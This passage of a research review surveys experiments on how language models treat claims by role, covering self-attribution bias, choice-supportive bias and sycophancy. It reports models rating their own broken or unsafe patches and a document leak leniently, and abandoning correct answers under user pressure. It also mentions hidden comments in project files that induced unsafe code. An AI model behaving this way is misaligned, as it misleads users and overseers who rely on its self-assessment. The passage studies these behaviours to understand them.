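The main objection to Tsui's comparison is that moving the error to the user's message also gives the model a new message to write. Tsui concedes this and describes the size of the blind spot as a property of the controlled design. The 64.5 percent average is therefore not an estimate of how much the label matters or how often models overlook their own mistakes in everyday use.

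Several of Tsui's own results suggest that the unfinished message explains part of the difference between the two conditions. Some models, including Qwen3-32B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-Small-24B, often added nothing after the planted error. Tsui counts an empty continuation as a failure to correct, which is reasonable if the question is whether the user ends up with the right answer. But an empty response to a new user message would be much stranger than stopping after a complete answer, so the user condition gives models less opportunity to fail this way.

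The blind spot was also much larger when the planted text already included a final answer than when it stopped at the faulty reasoning. In both cases the error was under the assistant label in an unfinished message, so something else must explain the difference, most plausibly how finished the text looked. Zhang and colleagues' snowballing study had found a similar effect of early commitment to an answer.

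Silence probably does not explain the whole blind spot. In the main tests on GSM8K-SC and PRM800K-SC, the model normally still had a final answer to state, so stopping was less natural, yet the blind spot was larger than on SCLI5. On those two datasets, the unfinished explanation may itself have made the model less likely to correct the error, whatever label the explanation carried.

Tsui's main comparison does not include a condition in which the error sits in a finished assistant message. That condition would separate the effect of the assistant label from the effect of the message boundary. Chen and colleagues later studied the label's effect by relabelling claims.

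*Cross-Context Review* (2026) proposes that a model should review its work in a fresh session, where the work appears as external input. It cites Tsui's average for the blind spot as a reason to expect that review in the same session will fail. The paper hypothesizes that a fresh session removes the blind spot, but does not measure this directly. A fresh session removes the assistant label, but it also starts a new message and discards the conversation that led to the work. Better reviews would be useful whichever change caused them, but they would not show that the assistant role had been suppressing corrections.

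## The view that models protect answers they take to be their own

A model may leave an error in its own turn uncorrected because it takes the error to be its own work. On this view, the behavior depends on whether the model believes it wrote the text, and the assistant label is only one sign that it did. A model could also infer authorship from a text's style, or from a plain statement such as "you wrote this".

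Two predictions distinguish this view from Tsui's. Under the same label, a model should go easier on text it wrote than on text from another source. And if someone tells the model that another author produced the text, the leniency should shrink, even though the text stays in the assistant's turn. Khullar and colleagues focused on who actually wrote the text. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) changed what they told the model about who wrote it. At first sight, the two studies' results conflict on whether telling a model who wrote something makes a difference.

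### One piece of work in three places

Khullar and colleagues asked ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI to judge computer code and the actions of software agents. In the baseline format, the work appeared in the user's message in a new conversation. In the previous-turn format, it appeared in an earlier assistant message, and the user then asked for a rating. In the same-turn format, the model produced the work and rated it within a single response. Khullar and colleagues call it self-attribution bias when a model rates the same work more favourably if the layout implies that the model produced it.

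The main coding task used problems from SWE-bench, a benchmark of problems reported in real software projects, that an older model had failed to fix. The tested model wrote a patch (a proposed change to the code) and rated how likely the patch was to be correct. The benchmark's tests checked whether the patch worked.

The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) measures how well such ratings separate working patches from broken ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen working patch has a higher rating than a randomly chosen broken one, with a tie counting as half. A judge that guesses scores 0.5 and a perfect judge scores 1.

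When GPT-5 judged its own patches, its AUROC was 0.99 at baseline, 0.92 when the patch was in an earlier assistant message (the previous-turn format), and 0.89 when it rated the patch in the response that produced it (the same-turn format). At these values, it would put about one, eight and eleven pairs in a hundred in the wrong order, respectively. These figures are for GPT-5's code only and are not an average over the ten models.

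If every rating had risen equally, the patches would have stayed in the same order and the AUROC would not have changed. The drop means that the ratings of broken patches rose more than those of working ones. An inability to detect broken patches can't explain this, because the same model distinguished them from working ones almost perfectly when the patches appeared in a user's message.

The bias also affected judgements of security. Khullar and colleagues hid comments in the project files that asked for unsafe code, and kept the cases in which the model had complied. In one setting, a model was five times as likely to approve such a patch when the layout implied that the model had written it. In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking confidential documents at 9 or 10 out of 10 at baseline, but at 0 when the leak appeared as its own action. Reversals in the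 opposite direction were five to ten times less common.

### When another model wrote the work

The formats differ in more than implied authorship. The baseline prompt introduces "a proposed code patch", which may invite more doubt than a request to rate "the above patch". Khullar and colleagues therefore had the models judge one another's work as well as their own. If the wording or placing the code in the assistant's turn were enough to produce the bias, the gap between formats should be the same whoever wrote the code.

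In the coding tasks, ratings rose mostly when the same model wrote and judged the patch, and the rise often disappeared when another model had written it. For example, when Claude Sonnet 4 judged GPT-5's patches, the AUROC stayed at 0.99 in both assistant-turn formats. This example is weaker evidence than the comparison across all the models, because Claude Sonnet 4 might be less prone to the bias regardless of who wrote the patch.

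This result may be compatible with the blind spot Tsui found, although the two seem to conflict because a script or another model had written the errors Tsui used. Tsui measured whether a model corrected an error without being asked, usually while continuing an unfinished message, whereas Khullar and colleagues asked the model directly for a rating. A model may leave someone else's error uncorrected in its own turn and still give it a low rating when a user asks.

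The control gave a different result in 200 computer-use scenarios, half of them involving scam emails, where ratings still shifted even though the tested models had not produced the actions. Part of the reason may be that a click or a short command has too little style to show a model that someone else chose it. The question also changes between formats, because the model judges the risk of a hypothetical action at baseline but judges an action it has apparently already taken in the other formats. Khullar and colleagues also excluded cases in which a model refused to accept that it had taken a harmful action, which removes some of the models least inclined to treat the action as their own.

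The judges had not written the essays on ethical questions either, but on average seven of the ten models shifted the other way, rating the essays as more harmful when the layout implied that the models had written them. Gemma 3 27B's shift was the largest, at 2.42 points out of ten. Implying that a model wrote a text is therefore not enough to make the model lenient, and it can make the model harsher when someone else wrote the text.

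### Showing or hiding a model's first answer

Kumaran and colleagues studied whether a model keeps an answer, which is closer to the everyday meaning of defending one. In their main task, the model chose between two latitudes for a city, such as 16.8 or 25.3 degrees for Ban Pa Sak. After it answered, the experimenters repeated the question and added a user message reporting another language model's advice and accuracy, which ranged from 50 to 100 percent. The adviser agreed, disagreed, or had its answer blanked out. The user then invited the model to change its answer. The experimenters had invented the adviser, so they could set its answer and accuracy.

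In half of the conditions, the model's own turn showed its first answer, as in "My answer is b". In the other half, "xx" replaced the letter. This was enough to hide the choice from the model, which would be impossible with a human participant.

Gemma 3 12B answered 2,000 questions in each of 36 conditions. It changed its first answer in 32.5 percent of cases when that answer was hidden and 13.1 percent when it was shown. When the adviser's answer was blanked out, the model never changed an answer it could see. Kumaran and colleagues call this effect choice-supportive bias, the psychological term for people's tendency to favour an option because they chose it. Showing the answer also raised the model's confidence in it by 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1. Hiding the answer raised the rate of change by 16.7 percentage points for Gemma 3 27B, 15.3 for GPT-4o and 24.5 for o1-preview, an early reasoning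 model, though all four models are now old.

Seeing the letter of its earlier answer gave Gemma no new information about the city, since it had produced that answer from the same question and knowledge and could do so again. Gemma might still have kept the answer for a more mundane reason than protecting it as its own, and Kumaran and colleagues tested two such reasons.

One possible explanation was that the model copied the visible letter without considering the question. To test this, the researchers asked it which of two two-digit numbers was even, a task on which it made no mistakes, and in one condition replaced its answer with the wrong one. The model changed the displayed wrong answer in 74.5 percent of cases and its own correct answer in 8.8 percent, so it was not simply copying.

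This condition also resembles planting a false claim under the assistant label. The user called the wrong answer the model's original answer, and the model still rejected it about three times in four. But that figure is an average over all the advice, including advice that backed the wrong answer. It also doesn't explain why the model rejected the answer. The model could have done so because the answer was false, or because it had not chosen that answer and would not have chosen it.

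The other possible cause was that a model relies more on text in the prompt than on facts it has to recall. Kumaran and colleagues tested this by inventing 400 cities and listing their latitudes in the prompt, so the model didn't have to recall them. The model changed its earlier answer in 33.2 percent of cases when that answer was hidden and in 17.2 percent when it was visible. The bias therefore doesn't depend on the model having to recall the facts.

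### When the user credits the answer to another model

Kumaran and colleagues then told Gemma that the original answer came from another language model of similar size, and the bias disappeared. Gemma changed the answer in 31.3 percent of cases when that answer was hidden and in 33.2 percent when it was shown, a difference well within chance.

The original answer probably stayed in the model's own turn. The supplementary methods include only the revised user message, in which the user tells the model that it "can see above" the original answer, but almost the same words in the standard version refer to the line in the model's turn. If the answer did stay there, the text under the assistant label was identical in both experiments, and a sentence from the user was enough to cancel the effect. That would be strong evidence against the idea that the label alone makes a model hold on to an answer.

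The revised message also described the other model's accuracy as unknown, while stating the adviser's, and it gave Gemma the option to change "the original answer of LLM 1" instead of its own. Both changes could make Gemma more likely to abandon the visible answer. Even so, Gemma gave weight to its own earlier answer and none to the other model's, whereas a model responding only to evidence should have favored the other model's. Another model's answer adds a second opinion, even if a weak one, while Gemma's earlier answer only repeats its own.

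### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Khullar and colleagues also showed models identical insecure patches and told each model that it had written the patch, that another model had, or nothing about the author. Each model's average ratings in the three conditions typically differed by no more than half a point on a ten-point scale. In Kumaran and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, naming another author removed the whole effect. The most obvious difference between the tests is where the text appeared.

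| Place of the text | The user says the model produced it | The user says another model produced it |
|---|---|---|
| User's turn (Khullar and colleagues) | Ratings barely differ from those with no stated author | Ratings barely differ from those with no stated author |
| Assistant's turn, as far as the prompts show (Kumaran and colleagues) | The model changes a visible answer in 13.1% of cases and a hidden one in 32.5% | The model changes a visible answer in 33.2% of cases and a hidden one in 31.3% |

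These results are compatible. Statements about authorship did little to make a model treat text in the user's turn as its own, but they did stop a model from treating text in the assistant's turn that way. Perhaps a model favours text only when the signs of authorship agree. They disagree when, for example, a patch arrives in a new conversation with the remark "you wrote this", because the conversation has no record of the model having written anything.

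Testing this explanation requires leaving a patch in the assistant's turn and telling the judge that another model wrote it. Khullar and colleagues may have done so without presenting it as a separate test. Their main text describes comparing models by placing one model's work in another's turn, but an appendix describes telling the judge that a different model had produced it. If they did tell the judge, the two studies agree even more closely, but the control is weaker evidence that models respond to their own wording, because the statement alone might have removed the bias.

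The disagreement is also partly about what counts as a small effect. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had ten newer models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, choose 20 story elements from a list of 200. The models then rated their own and one another's selections on a seven-point scale. The prompt described each selection as either "your own selection" or from "another language model", and half of these descriptions were false. Calling a selection the judge's own raised its average rating by 0.43 points, whichever model had made it, while the true source made no measurable difference.

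Chae and colleagues' clear effect and Khullar and colleagues' negligible one are similar in size. The first is about 7 percent of the range from 1 to 7, and the second, half a point, is 5 percent of the range from 0 to 10. Khullar and colleagues were comparing the effect of stated authorship with the much larger shifts that came from layout, which make half a point look negligible.

Chae and colleagues also had ratings of the same selections with no stated author, so they could tell whether each statement of authorship raised or lowered the ratings. Six of the ten models both raised their ratings of work described as theirs and lowered their ratings of work described as someone else's. GPT-5.5 only lowered its ratings of work described as someone else's, so "protecting its own answers" is a poor description of its apparent favouritism. In a follow-up with research proposals, the judges gave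 proposals described as their own higher marks for novelty but slightly lower marks for feasibility.

How much of an answer a model can check probably matters too. A judge can read a patch line by line, after which the author's name adds little. When the answer is a bare "b" to a question about an obscure city, the judge has little to consider except who chose the letter. Story elements fall somewhere in between, because no test settles whether a selection is original.

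Moral dilemmas are an extreme case, since they have no agreed answer. Wang and Koch (2026), in *Beyond Sycophancy*, asked eight models to answer 78 dilemmas on a seven-point scale. They then showed each model a position it had not preferred, described as the previous answer of the model itself, the user or another AI. GPT-4o came to favour the planted position over its original one in 91 percent of cases when the position was described as its own, 44 percent when it was described as the user's, and 17 percent when it was described as another AI's. In a smaller test, much of the effect depended on the word "your". GPT-4o adopted the position in 81 percent of cases after "Note that your previous answer was", but in 13 percent when the sentence kept "Note that" and dropped "your".

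The effect was far weaker in newer models. GPT-5.4 adopted the planted position in 13, 11 and 8 percent of cases, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 19, 12 and 7 percent. Kumaran and colleagues' main results come from Gemma 3 12B, a small model from early 2025. Some of the contrast with Khullar and colleagues' results may be due to the different models each team used.

One study measured ratings and the other measured choices. These measures can differ, since a small change in confidence can tip a choice between two options while hardly moving a rating, but they are also related. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) had models answer questions, state their confidence and later decide whether to give the answer to a user or withhold it. Stated confidence generally predicted that decision better than it predicted whether the answer was right. A model's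 rating of its own answer therefore partly reflects its readiness to stand by that answer.

### Do models simply favour predictable text?

A rival account attributes models' leniency towards their own text to its predictability. A model's own text consists mostly of tokens to which it gave high probability. If models rate predictable text highly, they will favour their own output even if they do not recognise it as theirs.

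The usual measure of predictability is perplexity. For a text of n tokens t₁ to tₙ it is

perplexity = exp[ −(1/n) Σ log p(tᵢ | everything before tᵢ) ].

A model that found four tokens equally likely at every step would have a perplexity of 4, and lower values mean more predictable text.

Both accounts originate in 2024 research on self-preference, a model judge's tendency to pick its own answers over other models'. As Chae and colleagues summarise it, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng found that models better at recognising their own text also favoured it more. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri found that judges preferred text with lower perplexity and attributed the bias to familiarity.

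Later studies have cast doubt on the size of this self-preference. A judge may prefer its own answer because that answer is better, or because it cannot identify the better one and guesses. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) replaced the judge's own wrong answer with a wrong answer from a different model and measured how often the judge preferred the replacement. The judges preferred it about as often as they had preferred their own. On average, uncertainty about which answer was better accounted for 89.6 percent of the self-preference measured in earlier experiments.

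Predictability does not neatly explain the self-preference that remains. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) compared texts of similar perplexity, using a ratio that is above 1 when judges favour themselves. For the most predictable quarter of texts, the ratio was still 1.48 on programming tasks, though only 1.03 on health questions. On the programming tasks, it rose to 1.88 for texts the judge recognised as its own. The comparison is somewhat rough, because a judge's own texts may be the most predictable ones within that quarter.

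Naming the model that wrote each answer doesn't necessarily strengthen self-preference either. The medical study *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that doing so reduced self-preference by about 8 percent. A model's name may be a poorer cue than the word "your", since the judge model would first have to identify the name as its own.

Predictability explains self-attribution bias less easily than self-preference, because the text stays the same and only its place in the conversation changes. Khullar and colleagues conclude that a preference for a certain style can't be the cause. That follows if predictability is a fixed property of a text, but under the formula it depends on everything that comes before. A patch that GPT-5 wrote after an assistant marker is bound to be highly predictable there, and may be less so inside a user's message. Another model's patch would probably gain less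 predictability from being placed after the assistant marker. These differences would produce the pattern in the coding tasks even if the model did not recognize who wrote each patch. A test would measure each patch's perplexity in both places and check whether the change in perplexity predicts the change in rating. Khullar and colleagues do not report such a measurement.

Chae and colleagues argue against predictability as the explanation because, after adjusting for differences in quality and strictness, they found that judges did not favour their own selections when the prompt named no author. This would be more convincing if the selections had been more like ordinary text. Each model showed recognisable preferences, but it was judging a shuffled list of sentences it had not written, and the study did not measure how predictable those sentences were to the model.

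Kumaran and colleagues' result is a stronger objection. The user's message named the author only after the answer had appeared, so it couldn't change how predictable the answer had been. It still determined whether the model kept that answer. At least in that experiment, the model was responding to what it had been told about authorship.

### Under contradiction

If models protect their answers, they should be slow to give them up when someone disagrees. Kumaran and colleagues compared Gemma's changes in confidence with those of an ideal reasoner that follows Bayes' rule. Suppose the model is 80 percent confident in its answer, and an adviser who is right 70 percent of the time picks the other option. The confidence that remains should be

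(0.8 × 0.3) ÷ (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) ≈ 0.63,

so the model should become less sure but keep its answer. In practice, opposing advice moved Gemma's confidence about 2.6 times as far as it should have when the first answer was hidden. When the answer was visible, the figure was still about 2, after Kumaran and colleagues had allowed for the boost that came from seeing it. Supporting advice moved it by close to the right amount.

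When another model gave opposing advice, Gemma still changed its answer less often if the answer was visible (39.2 percent) than if it was hidden (85.0 percent). Visibility made little difference to GPT-4o under opposing advice, where it changed 83.8 percent of visible answers and 87.9 percent of hidden ones. When the adviser's answer was blanked out, GPT-4o changed only 0.7 percent of visible answers, compared with 35.2 percent of hidden ones.

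Wang and Koch found a similar limit. After a model had adopted a planted moral position, they argued for its original position. GPT-4o kept the planted one in about 24 percent of cases, whether they had attributed it to GPT-4o, the user or another AI. Attribution strongly affected whether GPT-4o adopted the position, but they detected no effect on whether it kept the position when challenged.

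## The view that any earlier text pulls, and the user's often pulls hardest

On the third view, any claim already in the conversation pulls the model towards agreement, and a claim from the user often pulls harder than one from the assistant. When the user contradicts earlier assistant text, the model therefore often sides with the user. If models gave special protection to text under the assistant label, they should side with that text instead.

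Earlier research seemed to show that models were both too agreeable and too stubborn. Studies of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user whether or not the user is right, described models that gave way too easily, while other studies described models that kept their first solution and ignored the user's corrections. In the first version of their paper, from August 2025, Pan and colleagues pointed out that in these studies one speaker supplied more information than the other. In the sycophancy studies, nearly all the relevant information came from the user. In the studies of stubbornness, the user wrote a short question and some feedback, while the assistant wrote a long worked solution. A model that followed whoever supplied more information would look agreeable in the first kind of study and stubborn in the second.

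### Two speakers and one chair

To remove this imbalance, Pan and colleagues built a benchmark called UserAssist, in which the user and the assistant say equal amounts and neither offers any evidence. They take turns assigning numbers to symbols or colours to everyday objects, and they always disagree. A short conversation looks like this:

> (user message begins) The chair is green. (message ends) (assistant message begins) The chair is yellow. (message ends) (user message begins) The plate is brown. (message ends) (assistant message begins) The plate is black. (message ends) (user message begins) What is the color of the chair? Reply with the color only. (message ends) (assistant message begins)

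"Green" counts as siding with the user and "yellow" as siding with the assistant. The assistant's lines are prefill, but they are in finished messages, and the model always answers in a new one. There is therefore no unfinished message, which is what complicates Tsui's comparison.

The test set has 1,946 conversations about symbols and 1,042 about colours. The user states a value first in half of them, and the assistant does in the other half. This balance is essential because Pan and colleagues found that all the models except some base models leaned towards whichever value came later, regardless of who had stated it. If the user's value had always come last, this tendency would have looked like a preference for the user.

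The score for user–assistant bias is

(answers matching the user − answers matching the assistant) ÷ (answers matching the user + answers matching the assistant).

If 90 answers match the user and 10 match the assistant, the score is (90 − 10) ÷ (90 + 10) = +0.8. Scores range from +1, when the model always matches the user, to −1, when it always matches the assistant. The formula ignores answers that match neither speaker, which occasionally excludes a lot of data. The instruction-tuned Llama 3B matched neither speaker on 47 percent of the symbol questions, so its score on those questions describes only about half of its answers.

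A score of zero means that neither speaker has an advantage. It doesn't show how strongly earlier text influences the model, since a model could score zero by weighing both speakers equally, guessing between them, or always repeating the latest value.

### Which models favour the user

Pan and colleagues tested 52 models, half commercial and half open-weight. The open-weight results are more informative because they include both base models and their instruction-tuned versions, which developers have post-trained to follow instructions and hold conversations. The table combines each model's scores on symbols and colours, using the shares of answers Pan and colleagues report.

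| Open-weight models | Average score | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|
| Base | +0.06 | −0.26 to +0.28 |
| Instruction-tuned | +0.48 | +0.17 to +0.74 |
| Reasoning | +0.14 | −0.01 to +0.24 |

Llama 8B went from −0.02 as a base model to +0.74 after instruction tuning. Its probabilities changed even more. In the colour conversations, the base version assigned about equal probability to the user's colour and the assistant's, while the instruction-tuned version typically assigned the user's colour more than 2,000 times the probability of the assistant's.

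Among the commercial models, GPT-4o had the highest score, at about +0.78. The text of the paper's first version also puts GPT-4.1 near +0.8, but the published answer shares give +0.22 for GPT-4.1 and +0.74 for the smaller GPT-4.1 Mini, so the figure in the text is probably the Mini's. Most of the Claude 3 models also favoured the user. Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 scored close to zero, at +0.08 and −0.07.

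Pan and colleagues also describe GPT-5 as having little bias, but its average of +0.30 combines a slight lean towards the assistant on symbols (−0.12) with a strong lean towards the user on colours (+0.71). GPT-3.5 Turbo showed a similar contrast, with +0.01 and +0.57. One possible reason is that "X = 40" looks like a line of computer code, where a later value replaces an earlier one, while "the chair is green" looks like a remark about a chair that the user can see. If so, the score partly reflects how the model interprets the type of conversation. All of these commercial models date from August 2025 or earlier, and the companies have since replaced them several times.

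### Why the base models matter

Zhang and colleagues attributed snowballing to training in continuing text, which is the only training a base model has had. If that training were the whole explanation, a claim should influence a model about equally whichever speaker made it, and the base models' average is close to that prediction. The preference for one speaker appears only after post-training.

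All nine instruction-tuned models scored above zero. If post-training had taught them to favor the assistant's words in general, they should have scored below zero. In their fine-tuning experiments, Pan and colleagues found evidence that training on human preferences is one source of the shift.

However, the base models are weaker evidence than their average suggests. Their scores range from −0.26 for Qwen 1.5B to +0.28 for Qwen 32B, so the average hides leanings in opposite directions. A base model may also score near zero simply because it doesn't distinguish the roles from their markers. And Pan and colleagues had to begin the base models' answers for them, with words such as "The color of the chair is", while the chat models answered unaided. That difference probably doesn't explain the contrast between base and chat models, because the contrast remained when they gave every open-weight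 model the same opening and compared the probabilities of the two answers.

### What arbitrary values leave out

People rarely take turns with a chatbot assigning colours to chairs, so Pan and colleagues rewrote the symbol conversations as everyday claims. In one, the user says that a jar on the counter contains 23 paperclips, the assistant says 54, and the user later asks how many there are. They ran this version only on open-weight models. Across 22 of them, scores on the everyday claims correlated at 0.71 with the original symbol scores and 0.81 with the colour scores (1 would mean that the scores rise and fall together exactly). When they compared probabilities instead of answers for 12 models, the correlations were 0.75 and 0.90.

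Models that favour the user about symbols mostly also favour the user about paperclips. But the comparison mixes base, instruction-tuned and reasoning models, and differences between those groups alone could produce much of the correlation. The correlation therefore doesn't show that the test can predict which of two similar chat models will side with the user more.

In the paperclip example, the preference for the user's answer may not be a bias, since the user might be able to see the jar. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that zero isn't always the right score, and that a model acting as a fact-checker should favour its own claims over the user's.

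The more serious omission is that nothing in these conversations can be known to be false. The chair has no real colour. Pan and colleagues chose this so that the model's knowledge could not influence the result, but it means that a model can't make an error in UserAssist, let alone defend or correct one. A high score shows whose word the model takes when it has no other evidence, but not that it would accept the user's word against the evidence or give up a correct answer of its own.

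### Does confident wording pull harder?

If earlier text influences a model's answer, a firmly worded claim might influence it more than a tentative one. In *Ask Don't Tell*, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) took 40 debatable questions, such as whether couples with the same mother tongue have stronger bonds, and rewrote each as a plain statement, a belief ("I believe that ...") and a conviction ("I am convinced that ..."). They gave these to GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and had two models score the replies for sycophancy, including flattery and reluctance to disagree.

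Questions drew almost no sycophancy. In the team's statistical model, where higher numbers mean more sycophancy, questions scored −2.93, plain statements −0.14, beliefs 0.72 and convictions 0.82. Dubois and colleagues conclude that sycophancy rises with the certainty the user expresses. The step from belief to conviction fits that conclusion, but it is small. The larger step from statement to belief is harder to explain by certainty, because "I believe that al dente pasta is better" is, if anything, more tentative than "Al dente pasta is better". But the longer sentence attributes the opinion to a person, whom the model would have to contradict.

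Bhalla and Gligorić (2026), in *SWAY*, isolated certainty more cleanly. They added a remark to each question that pushed either towards an answer or away from it, at three levels of confidence from "I think maybe" to "I'm certain". Their score is

S = log₁₀ [(share choosing the answer when pushed towards it) ÷ (share choosing it when pushed away)],

with a tiny constant added to both shares to avoid dividing by zero. If a model picks the answer in 80 percent of cases when pushed towards it and in 40 percent when pushed away, the ratio is 2 and S is about 0.3. An S of 1 means a ratio of ten.

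Across six models, more confident remarks mostly had a larger effect, most reliably when they were phrased as instructions. On moral dilemmas from Reddit, Mistral Large 3's score for instructions rose from 0.27 at low confidence to 0.64 at high confidence, which raises the ratio from about 2 to more than 4. When Llama 4 Scout chose the better of two answers, its score for instructions rose from 0.28 to 1.83 as confidence increased, but its score for questions stayed near zero at every confidence level.

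Some of the extreme scores are less meaningful than they look. Mistral's highest, 5.97 (a ratio of almost a million), probably means only that the model never chose the answer when pushed away from it, so the tiny constant set the ratio. On debate questions, confident remarks pushed Claude Haiku 4.5 in the opposite direction, with a score of −0.35 overall and −0.97 when the remark was a question. Researchers therefore can't correct for confident wording by subtracting a fixed amount from every model's results.

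Unlike the previous two studies, *Challenging the Evaluator* (Kim and Khashabi, 2025) used questions with a right answer. Eight models answered multiple-choice questions and wrote out their reasoning, and the user then proposed a different answer. The last two columns separate cases where the model's first answer was right from cases where the user's answer was right.

| What the user wrote | Model switched, all cases | Model had been right | Model had been wrong |
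|---|---|---|---|
| "The answer should be C" | 84.5% | 75.7% | 92.9% |
| "Are you sure? I think the answer is C" | 53.8% | 42.5% | 64.5% |
| The bare answer, with a request to assess it | 24.1% | 16.4% | 31.7% |

None of these messages gives a reason. Yet after the firmest one, the models abandoned three-quarters of their correct answers, compared with 45.2 percent when the user supplied a full argument for a wrong answer. The models had produced these correct answers themselves, and the answers were still visible in the assistant's turn, so the result is hard to reconcile with any strong general tendency to protect such text.

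It is less clear how much of the difference is due to confidence. A model can read "The answer should be C" as an order to write C, while the bare answer came with a request to weigh it against the model's earlier analysis. The models may have resisted the bare answer because the user had asked them to think about it, rather than because it sounded less sure.

All three studies changed only the user's wording, so they don't show whether "I'm certain the journey takes 2 hours 25 minutes" influences a model more than "I think maybe it does" when the assistant wrote the statement.

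### Choosing between claims and checking one

Tsui's results seem to show the opposite, with models leaving errors alone in the assistant's turn and correcting them in the user's. This is partly because the two sets of results describe different tasks. Suppose the assistant has said that the train journey takes 2 hours 25 minutes, and the user correctly replies that it takes 2 hours 35. A model that adopts the user's figure will give the right duration without doing any subtraction. If the user never objects, the model has no other figure to adopt. It has to treat the first one as possibly wrong, work out the duration again and choose its new result over the figure already in the text.

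A model can be good at one of these tasks and bad at the other. The table compares three of the models that appear in both UserAssist and Tsui's experiments.

| Model | UserAssist score (symbols, colours) | Self-correction blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | +0.53, +0.95 | 83% on trivial questions, 97% and 89% on harder ones |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | +0.56, +0.58 | 18% on trivial questions |
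| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.03, −0.12 | 41% |

Llama chose the user's colour over the assistant's about 97 percent of the time, yet it almost never corrected an error in its own turn. Qwen also strongly favoured the user, but its blind spot on the same trivial questions was less than a quarter the size of Llama's. Claude Sonnet 4 had no clear preference between speakers and still had a substantial blind spot. Three models are too few to establish how the two measures are related in general, but these results show that one can't be inferred from the other.

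The distinction also exposes a weakness in the simplest form of the third view, which holds only that each claim pulls with a certain strength and the user's pulls hardest. On that view, a false claim should be hardest to correct in the user's message, but Tsui found the opposite. The view can explain this only by adding a second quantity, how often the model checks a claim at all.

The two findings could fit together if a model trusts the user more when it can't check a claim, but also checks the user's claims more often. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model rechecks 10 percent of the claims in its own turn and 80 percent of those in the user's message, always gets the right result when it does, and otherwise accepts what it reads. When it can't check anything, it believes the user nine times in ten. This model would score +0.8 in UserAssist. In Tsui's experiment, it would reach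 the right answer 10 percent of the time when the error is in its own turn and 80 percent when the error is in the user's, a blind spot of 1 − 0.10/0.80, or 87.5 percent.

The speaker is only part of what prompts a model to check a claim. Kim and Khashabi also showed the models the same two arguments side by side and asked them to pick the more accurate one. The models chose the opposing argument in 43.6 percent of cases, compared with 56.1 percent when the user presented it as a reply. When their original answer had been right, the figures were about 31 and 45 percent. GPT-4o mini was an exception and switched more often in the side-by-side version.

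*Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) gives more recent evidence from seven models, including GPT-5.5, in five languages. The user's message contained a false statement from a school or university subject. In one version, the user asked directly whether the statement was true. In others, a student wanted search terms for an exam, or a professor wanted academic papers on the subject. The models objected to the statement less often when the user wanted help with something else, although the gap was small for the two Qwen 3.5 models. They also objected less often when the prompt gave the statement more authority, for instance by attributing it to a textbook instead of a friend.

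The models often recognised the falsehood when the user asked about it but let it pass when the user asked for a reading list. The statement carried the user's label every time, so the label can't account for the difference. Starting the reply with "Wait a minute" made the models object more often, much as "Wait" did for errors in the assistant's turn in Tsui's experiments, but it also made them object to some true statements.

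## Claims attributed to a third party

A role-swap experiment with only two speakers can't show whether attributing a false claim to the assistant makes a model less likely to correct it or attributing it to the user makes correction more likely. Suppose a model corrects the false train duration in 20 percent of trials when the assistant stated it and in 70 percent when the user did. Attributing the same claim to a third party, such as a travel website, provides a correction rate to compare with both figures.

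If the model lets the website's mistake pass about as often as the assistant's, the assistant label has no added effect, and the text itself accounts for the influence. If the website's mistake has less influence than the same mistake from either speaker, it matters whether the claim comes from a participant in the conversation. A model might defend the assistant's claims because it has apparently made them and go along with the user's to be agreeable, but neither reason applies to a website. The website might also have more influence than either speaker, most likely because it seems more reliable.

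### Who vouches for the claim

Experimenters can bring in a third party in several ways, which differ in who vouches for the claim. A user who quotes a website isn't necessarily vouching for the claim, but presumably thought it worth mentioning. The model also has only the user's word that the claim appears there.

If the user supplies the page itself, the model can read the claim in context and compare it with the rest of the page. The page's author then vouches for the claim, and the user for little more than the page's relevance.

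A tool can return a result without any person asserting it. The model requested the result, and whoever connected the tool implied that it works. A calculator is also normally better at arithmetic than a person, so accepting its output is usually sensible, even in the rare case that it is wrong.

Another model's answer has no such backing. It comes from a system with roughly the same knowledge and weaknesses as the model reading it, and rejecting it offends nobody. Models can give such an answer little weight. For example, Kumaran and colleagues found that Gemma stopped favouring a visible answer once the user credited it to another model.

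### Strangers, experts and textbooks

*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) attributes the same false claim to the user, to a neutral third party, or to an apparently credible source, such as an expert, an authoritative reference or several independent sources that agree. Models followed the credible source far more often than they followed the user's own belief. When nothing supported the claim, they followed the user more often than they followed the neutral third party.

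A claim can sway a model even when the user has expressed no belief in it, so a tendency to agree with the user can't fully explain the effect. Neither can the text alone, because identical claims had different effects depending on who made them. Attributing a claim to the user gave it some extra influence, but less than attributing it to an apparently reliable source did.

The paper also tests whether it matters how the false answer reaches the model. In one version, the model calls a lookup tool, which returns the false answer. In the other, the user reports that the tool returned it. For most models, the user's report had nearly as much influence as the tool's actual output. The effect came mainly from the answer appearing to be the result of a lookup, and only partly from the role label.

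These patterns also held when the claim contradicted an answer the model had already given. In that version, the assistant's turn contains the model's own answer and the false claim comes from elsewhere, so the comparison doesn't show how much influence the claim would have had if the assistant had made it.

*Pushback in a Haystack* covers a wider range of ordinary sources. It uses 2,685 false statements, made from the wrong options of 179 multiple-choice items on subjects from anatomy to astronomy, and 895 true ones, across the five languages. The student who wanted search terms credited the statement to a textbook, a teacher, a friend, the internet or nobody. The professor who wanted papers credited it to their own research, a colleague, a friend, the internet or nobody.

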